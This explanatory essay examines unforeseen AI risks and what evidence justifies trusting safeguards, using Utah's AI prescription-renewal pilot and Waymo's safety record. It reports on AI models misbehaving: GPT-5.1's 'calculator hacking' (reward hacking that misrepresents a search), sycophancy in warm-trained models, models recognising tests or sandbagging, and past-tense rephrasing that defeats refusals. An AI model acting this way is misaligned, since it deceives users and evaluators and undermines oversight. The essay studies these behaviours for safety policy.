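# Unforeseen Risks from AI and What Is Known About Safeguards That Would Justify Trust

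## What is unknown when an AI system is new

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or inform decisions in medicine, hiring, policing and public benefits, and governments must decide which systems to allow and on what terms. They usually have to decide after a developer has tested a system but before many people have used it. Some of the harms that follow are ones nobody had anticipated at that point, and these are the unforeseen risks of AI. Regulators and developers put safeguards in place against both foreseen and unforeseen harms, and one can ask what evidence would justify relying on any of these safeguards.

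Utah officials faced such a decision in October 2025. Doctronic, a company whose software talks with patients about their health, wanted permission for the software to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. State and federal laws do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah's legislature had created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to suspend particular rules for a company, for a limited time, while the state gathers data.

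Most of Doctronic's evidence concerned a task other than renewing prescriptions. Its proposal, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the consultations, and its treatment plan agreed in 99.2%. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly involves diagnosing someone who has just fallen ill, whereas renewing a prescription requires judging whether a drug the patient has taken for months or years still suits them. The company could also point to more than 14 million chats, but the software could not lawfully renew a prescription in any of them.

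Refusal could also have harmed patients. According to the proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and patients who run out of a drug while waiting for an appointment may stop taking it. The officials approved the proposal under a twelve-month agreement with conditions. The software may renew only listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and may not renew controlled substances or start a new treatment. A physician checks renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, physicians review a monthly sample of 5 to 10% of renewals. The programme began in December 2025 (Deseret News, 2026).

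In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The state declined the next day because, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal, and so was already operating at the ordinary standard of care. That is a fair answer about the first phase, but it doesn't address what anyone could know about the third, in which most renewals would go out unreviewed.

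### Risk, uncertainty and unforeseen risk

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight kept the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, because he thought its ordinary use for any chance of something bad hid an important difference. People can measure a chance when they can form a group of similar instances. An insurer with records of thousands of houses knows roughly how many will burn next year, though not which. When a situation is "in a high degree unique", there is no such group, and people can only offer opinions. Knight called this uncertainty. He also noticed that people express such opinions as odds anyway, and then feel about them as they would about any other probability. His warning still applies to official risk assessments, where a percentage may be an opinion rather than a figure based on counting similar cases.

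For AI policy, a risk is usefully defined as a possible harm whose likelihood one can estimate from data or a sound model. Under uncertainty, the possible harms are known, but nobody can estimate their likelihood with confidence. Uncertainty can become risk as experience accumulates. When Utah signed, wrongly approved renewals were an uncertainty because the harm was known but there were no renewals to count. Once a physician has judged each of several hundred renewals, wrong approvals start to become a risk in Knight's sense, at least for the drugs and patients in that group.

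Other harms emerge more slowly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board worried that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without a proper reassessment could stay on outdated or poorly suited treatment for months or years. A harm that takes years to appear will hardly show up in a twelve-month pilot, however carefully physicians check each renewal.

An unforeseen risk, or "unknown unknown", is a harm that nobody had listed when the decision was made. Knight adds a similar factor "for completeness", namely events so unexpected by anyone that they scarcely count as errors of judgement. Nobody can give an example from a decision still in progress, because a harm that someone can name is no longer unforeseen. Yet the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Doctronic to have a plan to "monitor and minimize both identified and unknown risks". The part about unknown risks makes more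 sense as a duty to keep looking for them, since nobody could measure the reduction of a risk that has not been identified. Some of the agreement's other terms serve that purpose by requiring the company to log every decision point in the software, report monthly and tell patients how to complain to the state.

An unforeseen risk may still have been foreseeable, and much depends on who is asked to list the risks. The Utah Department of Commerce points out that several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch and proposed a large number of changes, many of which were adopted. But the licensing board, whose members have decades of practice among them, learned of the pilot only once it was running. In May 2026, about five months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was still considering in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the software should have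 access to the health record kept by a patient's regular provider.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Under its agreement with Doctronic, Utah's AI office can end the pilot at any time, for any reason, by sending an email. A new technology seldom stays this easy to control. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, built a theory on this observation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people could control it but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

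Control is lost in ordinary ways, as customers come to depend on the product, firms invest in it, and other organisations arrange their work around it. Utah may be seeing the start of this. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state's pilots had taken in three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI), and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Withdrawing a service that hospitals have planned their staffing around would be more disruptive than cancelling a trial with one start-up, which inconveniences a few hundred people. Early rules become difficult to change in a similar way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues, using the internet as its example, that the first choices of designers and policymakers set paths that their successors find hard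 to leave.

Collingridge thought people could act despite his dilemma, though it is often cited as proof that nothing can be done. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes the same point about AI, and treats the dilemma as a product of human decisions and institutions, which people can change. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge far more than they engage with his arguments, and they recover much of his practical advice. Because early knowledge will be poor, he recommended choices that are easy to correct. That means keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still work tolerably after a mistake, and favouring many small units over a few very large ones. Utah's terms come close to following this advice, because the pilot is small and short and the state can cancel it.

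The advice is harder to follow for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later reply to Collingridge in the *UCLA Law Review*, considers the state of knowledge and the means of control separately. It finds that societies have had most trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and loosely defined. Renewing prescriptions from a fixed list of drugs is a well-defined task, but a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and is built into many companies' products, closely fits the description of a diffuse capability. Its effects also depend heavily on how people choose to use it.

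### The evidence dilemma

More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, helped prepare the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers general-purpose models. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early may entrench an ineffective or even harmful rule, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

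This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, with two differences. First, Collingridge worried about a technology becoming entrenched, but here a bad rule can become entrenched too, so acting early carries its own danger. Second, AI systems change faster than researchers can gather evidence about them, so waiting is less certain to reveal the consequences than it is in Collingridge's account. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. They reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and models have since gone far past that. By the time a careful study of a model appears, many of its users may have moved on to its successor.

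Legal scholars have an older name for part of this, the "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, which makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. For instance, some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not capture.

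Even Utah's modest pilot has a version of this difficulty. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to feed clinical outcomes back into the software's training and to update its guidelines regularly. These updates are sensible, but because of them the software working largely unsupervised in the third phase may differ from the software that physicians checked in the first.

Bengio and colleagues trace the difficulty of managing these risks to four obstacles:

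- Gaps in science: developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave or explain why it produced a given output, and tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour in use (the "evaluation gap").
- Unequal information: developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how it did in internal tests, and much of this they keep to themselves.
- Market failures: a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while the costs of harm often fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.
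- Slow institutions: governments and universities struggle to build expertise and coordinate at the speed of AI development, even as products in many sectors and countries come to rely on the same few models.

Gaps in the science and unequal access to information create the evidence dilemma. Better evidence would ease it, but would not by itself change a firm's incentives or make a parliament act faster. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should draw on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies, as well as on records of past harm. This makes the choice between acting without evidence and waiting for people to be harmed less stark. How far these other kinds of evidence can justify acting early remains in dispute.

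### Incidents, safeguards and warranted trust

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Suppose Doctronic's software renews apixaban, a blood thinner on Utah's list, for a patient who has started taking ibuprofen daily and does not mention it. The combination makes bleeding more likely, and the patient is hospitalized with a bleed. That would be an incident even though the software did only what it was built to do.

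A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could easily have caused one. If the pharmacist in the same story asks about painkillers before handing over the tablets, the renewal becomes a near miss. Near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm, but only if someone notices them. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician reviews every renewal, and the company must report how often the physician and the software agree. In the third phase, at least nine renewals in ten will get no such review unless the patient, the pharmacist or the software refers the case to a doctor. The state will then see a smaller share of the near misses while the number of renewals grows.

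A safeguard is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. The physician's check before a prescription renewal reaches the pharmacy is an organisational safeguard. The term covers any measure with this purpose, whether or not it works, so the check is still a safeguard when a tired physician approves everything on the screen.

Warranted trust is reliance justified by evidence that a system does what people rely on it to do. A pharmacist who fills the software's renewals without checking them trusts the software. That trust would be warranted if physicians had checked a large number of renewals, for similar drugs and similar patients, and had found very few mistakes. The study of 500 urgent-care cases cannot provide that evidence. Utah's third phase adds a patient satisfaction score, which will show whether patients trust the software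 but will provide very little evidence about whether they should. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement also includes more relevant measures, such as the rate of agreement between physician and software, but does not set a passing figure for them.

### From release to trust

It usually takes governments several steps to establish justified trust in a new AI system. A developer tests the system and releases it, and at some point it harms someone. If the victim or a bystander recognises what has happened, they may report it. Enough reports, or a single shocking one, may lead a regulator or legislature to require a safeguard. Somebody then has to find out whether the safeguard works, because without that evidence the legal requirement gives people no more reason to trust the system than they had before.

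Much of this process depends on reporting. Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, so governments need a way to learn about harms that occur in use. Reports can show which existing legal powers cover a problem and where a new one is needed. Utah wrote some of its safeguards before the first report, but otherwise follows this process. Patients can complain to the state, Doctronic must pass on complaints and any bad health outcome of which it "becomes aware", and the AI office reports its findings to the legislature. These steps depend on someone linking the harm to the software. A patient who spends a year on the wrong dose without making that link will not complain, and the legislature will not hear of the case.

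## Why harms go unseen before release

If testers catch a harm before release, no one has to suffer or report it. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments rely partly on test results to decide whether to release a model. But these results don't reliably predict how the model will behave in use, a problem known as the evaluation gap. The gap exists partly because tests cover few situations, sometimes measure the wrong thing, and can increasingly be distinguished from real use by the models being tested. Harms also go unseen because of how developers train models, because systems that behave well alone can behave badly together, and because developers keep much of what they learn private.

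### Incomplete training targets

Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they train it towards something they can measure, such as a score from human raters or an automatic grader. The model may then raise its score in ways its developers would reject if they saw them, which researchers call reward hacking.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 developed a habit of this kind. It sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which the company's researchers named "calculator hacking". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it as the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 models they studied. The later GPT-5.4 still did this in about 35 of every 100,000 responses.

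When a model uses a browser to calculate a sum, it does little damage in itself, but a user who believes the model searched the web may trust the answer too much. Tests can easily miss this behaviour, because a grader that checks only whether the sum is right will pass the response. A developer who had known that the training target was incomplete would probably have changed it.

### Untested inputs and uses

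People can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, in any wording, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests. Small changes in wording can matter. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models that refused a harmful request complied when someone rephrased it in the past tense.

Testers also choose their examples for a purpose, so the sample is unrepresentative as well as small. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests consist of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. They are useful for stress-testing a model, and Williams and colleagues checked whether they also predict what happens in ordinary use. They looked at types of forbidden content, such as sexual material, whose frequency in ChatGPT had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The tests had correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little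 better than chance.

The same researchers then sampled real conversations between users and an older model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted the misbehaviour in the replies. This "deployment simulation" got the direction right 92% of the time for the same types of content.

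However, the conversations come from the past, and people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked its predecessor for. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will also probably not turn up in a simulation of one million.

### High scores and poor results in use

A test can cover the right subject and still measure the wrong thing. Language models now do very well on medical licensing questions, which supply all the relevant facts about a patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, examines what happens when an ordinary person has to supply those facts.

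Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on what the patient in each should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, each randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home.

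When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what the patient should do.

The transcripts help explain the drop. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

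Scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with these results. Tests with simulated patients, played by another language model, did not predict them well either. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the problem is relevant to Utah's pilot, where a patient might not think to mention the ibuprofen they take every day. An exam question that lists all of a patient's drugs cannot measure how often that will happen.

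Scores on common benchmarks can also stay the same while a model gets worse in other ways. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound friendlier. They rewrote the AI's replies in real conversations to be more empathetic, trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the result. They then compared the warm models with the originals on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

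The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points, and Bengio and colleagues repeat that range, but the average increase in the main results is 7.4 points. It rose to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. For comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models to sound cold, and those models' error rates changed little or fell. This suggests that the warmth, not the retraining itself, caused the extra errors.

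On MMLU and GSM8K, standard benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only those two scores would have seen little wrong. However, the four question sets that exposed the problem are also popular tests. The study is therefore good evidence that a developer can't infer one kind of performance from another, but weaker evidence that standard tests would miss the problem altogether. The warm models did worst when the user was sad, and few standard tests include a sad user.

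Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study as evidence that models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 "real interactions". In the study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, 6,234 nurses and physicians assessed about 307,000 calls with an AI agent that handles patient education, follow-up and administration. The phrase "real interactions" is misleading, because Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, says it hired these clinicians to make "test calls". The study is better evidence of what a company can achieve with a very large test than of what happens to patients.

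### Models that recognise tests

Test results are a good guide to how a model will behave after release only if it behaves similarly during testing. If it can tell testing from real use, it may behave better during tests, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of how well different models recognise tests. It showed twelve models 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

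The researchers summarised the results using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. The twelve models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones, though the oldest Anthropic model was also small, so size may explain part of Anthropic's improvement.

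These figures measure what a model can do when asked. Li and colleagues did not study whether models think about tests unprompted or act on their suspicions. Williams and colleagues found some evidence on this by monitoring GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, depending on the type of test, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The monitor also flagged such reasoning as affecting the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated conversations.

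A model may also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones to some degree in every model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that test awareness has several dimensions, and that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which dimension was measured.

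### Systems that interact

Developers mostly test one model at a time, but companies increasingly build teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis, so to catch 95% of them the program would have to treat at least 27 patients. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, so the average would be at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how far to sacrifice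 one goal for the other, and the researchers measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

Each team had one manager and eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the team's programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and about 5 points or less for the remaining two.

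Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Each coder concentrated on its own part of the program. Compared with single agents, teams less often ran the whole program on patient data, less often noticed that it was missing cases, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents outperformed teams by about 24 points, but by only about 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, partly because the AI model that labelled the behaviours had been given the outcome of each run.

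Developers usually want an agent to stick to its assigned task, so a test of a single agent would not count this behaviour as a fault. Performance on one task also did not predict performance on another. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the team of Mythos Preview agents was only 3 points less safe than the single agent, the smallest gap of any model.

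Letting the agents discuss the work in a group chat or review each other's code did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The 59-point gap shows that a model's results on its own can be a very poor guide to its results in a team. It is not an estimate of what would happen in a hospital, because all five models were Anthropic's and the researchers deliberately chose conflicting goals.

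Interactions between different companies' systems are harder to test because no developer has all of the systems before release. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a fault in one model can affect every product that uses it, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses.

### What developers know and regulators do not

Developers sometimes know about problems that regulators don't. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep details of their training data private, including intellectual property, competition and security. Secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Whatever the reason, it deprives regulators of useful evidence. For instance, developers can filter training data to stop a model from learning about biological threats, but outsiders who don't know what was removed will find it harder to judge what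 the model might have learned.

Independent researchers can rarely afford to train a comparable model themselves. The cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if this continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Developers also hold the records of how people use their models. Williams and colleagues measured how much this matters by running their simulation on both OpenAI's recent data and WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts of how often models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44 with the public data and 1.75 with the private data. An outside auditor can therefore learn something from public conversations, but the developer can make a better forecast. Companies could not simply publish their records, because these contain users' private conversations.

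Regulators may know least about the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading companies had more capable systems internally than the public could use. A regulator who examined only released products would learn little about the unreleased ones. These can cause harm before release because companies also deploy models to their own staff.

### How much better testing could catch

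Testing has improved, though, and already catches a great deal. Researchers discovered the problems with warm models and teams of agents through experiments, without waiting for someone to be hurt. Hippocratic AI also reports that its agent's rate of correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 99.38% over four versions, and that the clinicians found no advice in the latest version that raised concerns about severe harm.

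Those figures come from the company's own evaluation, and clinicians probably describe symptoms more clearly than the members of the public Bean and colleagues studied. Small error rates also matter when a system handles many calls. At 99.38%, about 6 calls in every 1,000 would include advice that was not fully correct, even if most of the mistakes were harmless. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, writes in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* that its safety process lets more than 95% of patient calls run on "auto-pilot".

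Deployment simulation has a similarly mixed record. An automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, although the researchers established this only in hindsight and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they predicted a rate of calculator hacking 21 times too low. They attribute this mainly to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT, some of which they have since fixed. Across the 20 types of misbehaviour they tracked, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, though they did better where rates changed substantially.

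Better testing could help most with unrepresentative samples and misleading scores. Developers can draw tests from real conversations. They can also run trials with ordinary users before launch, as Bean and colleagues recommend for healthcare. These tests and trials would still miss some rare failures and new uses.

More realistic tests would also be harder for models to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a model could reasonably suspect a test however convincing the details are, because many of the dangers the institute tests for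 arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to AI models.

Developers can test teams of agents as well as single ones, but they cannot try every combination of systems that their customers will create. Testing can reveal the results of an incomplete training target, such as calculator hacking, but the developer has to change the training to fix the target, and then test again.

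Of the reasons harms go unseen before release, only the information gap between developers and regulators could be made worse by better testing. The most accurate forecasts use conversations that only developers hold, so as these methods improve, developers will learn more about their models than regulators can. Regulators will get that evidence only if developers choose to share it or the law requires them to.

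## What a short safety record can prove

Once people start using a system, its record also becomes evidence. That record is often clean in the first months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system with a serious but uncommon fault will usually get through its first few hundred cases without trouble. We can use simple statistics to calculate how much a clean record rules out.

### The rule of three

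Suppose a system has the same chance of failing, p, each time someone uses it, and that a failure in one use makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through one use is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, one can look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

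(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, after n uses without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. This means that if the true rate were any higher, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system is safe, since that would also depend on what else is known about the system.

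Physicians in Utah's pilot check the software's prescription renewals for the first 1,250 patients. If they found no mistakes in the first 250 renewals, counting one per patient, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none in all 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or about 1 in 420. Utah might accept that rate for minor mistakes. But if the software missed a fatal drug interaction once in every 20,000 renewals, there would be a 94% chance that no such miss occurred in the 1,250 the physicians checked.

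One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. A record with failures can still support the same claim, but it has to be longer.

### How far a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars are a good test of this reasoning because human drivers have a long record to compare them with. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial in their RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a single death to show they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

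At the average rate, we would expect about three deaths in 275 million miles of driving. When three rare events are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%.

If one person did die, the cars would need about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, addresses this problem with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with earlier beliefs. Under this method, the number of extra miles also depends on how confident one was beforehand that the engineers had met their safety goal. A regulator using this method would need good grounds for that earlier confidence.

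Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer than showing that they are no worse. The test has to limit two kinds of mistake: declaring the cars safer when they aren't, and missing a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock allowed a 5% chance of the first and a 20% chance of the second. Statisticians describe the latter as 80% power. If λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ the cars' true rate, the distance needed is:

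n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The two numbers on top come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, halving a small gap roughly quadruples the distance. Cars that were 20% safer than people would need more than 11 billion miles to show it, and cars that were 5% safer would need 215 billion. More common events need far fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock calculated:

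| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no event, to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show the cars are 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A larger fleet can cover the distance sooner. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that 10,000 cars could drive in six weeks what takes 100 cars more than 12 years. But a company is unlikely to build 10,000 cars only to test them, so in practice the public would be using the cars while the evidence came in, which is an example of the evidence dilemma. Kalra therefore calls widespread deployment "the true test", and warns that overly strict standards might prevent it from ever happening.

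### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's first calculation. Its *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of 1,020, or 82% fewer.

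The human crash rate is partly an estimate. Police records miss many crashes, so Waymo raised the rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* notes that newer cars are much better than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

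The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's record independently. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the federal government requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo's competitors do not volunteer their mileage.

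Injury rates can be estimated precisely sooner than death rates because precision depends on the number of events, not directly on the number of miles. In RAND's figures, reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. With x events, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate, so Waymo's 180 or so injury crashes give a margin of about 15% either way.

Large differences also take fewer miles to detect, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains. RAND's figure of 161 million miles is for detecting a 20% reduction in injuries. The real reduction was much larger, so Waymo's researchers could report 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, a result summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

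A large difference in safety is easier to establish from a short record, as Waymo's figures for serious injuries show. Its cars were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have been in about 58. With so few crashes, the underlying average could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 would be 85% fewer than 58. The count could rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and has not always obtained them in time.

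The record on deaths is much less clear. At least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars during the period. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that this was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo from behind as it turned into a parking lot, falling into the road and being struck by another car.

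At the 2013 national rate, one would expect about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's total were two, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than a tenth of the national rate to more than twice that rate. This comparison is rough because RAND's benchmark includes freeways and Waymo's mileage does not. The benchmark also counts each death once, however many vehicles are in the crash, whereas a count of fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars includes crashes with several other vehicles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

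Nobody has blamed Waymo's car for the San Francisco crash, and the motorcyclist hit the other Waymo from behind. In a later fatal crash in Dallas, in August 2026, an SUV threw a pedestrian into the path of a Waymo that had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour. Police said nobody was at fault, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). The human death rate includes people who died through no fault of a particular driver, so leaving such deaths out of Waymo's record would be fair only if they were also left out of the human rate.

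The death rate of driverless cars can't be reliably inferred from their injury rate, because they have a different mix of crashes than human drivers and their ratio of deaths to injuries may therefore differ too. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Serious injuries have fallen even more than injuries overall, which makes a lower death rate likely, but there have been too few deaths to confirm it.

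More driving should show whether Waymo's death rate is below average. If the true rate were 80% below the 2013 average, Waymo would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a better than four-in-five chance of showing that the rate was below average. At its early 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month, it would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

### Differences between groups

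A good average can hide bad results for some people or places. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall but 4% more in Austin, where they had driven relatively little. By June 2026, after 21 million miles there, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than human drivers would have had. The two studies measure different things, but the early figure was too uncertain to justify alarm or reassurance.

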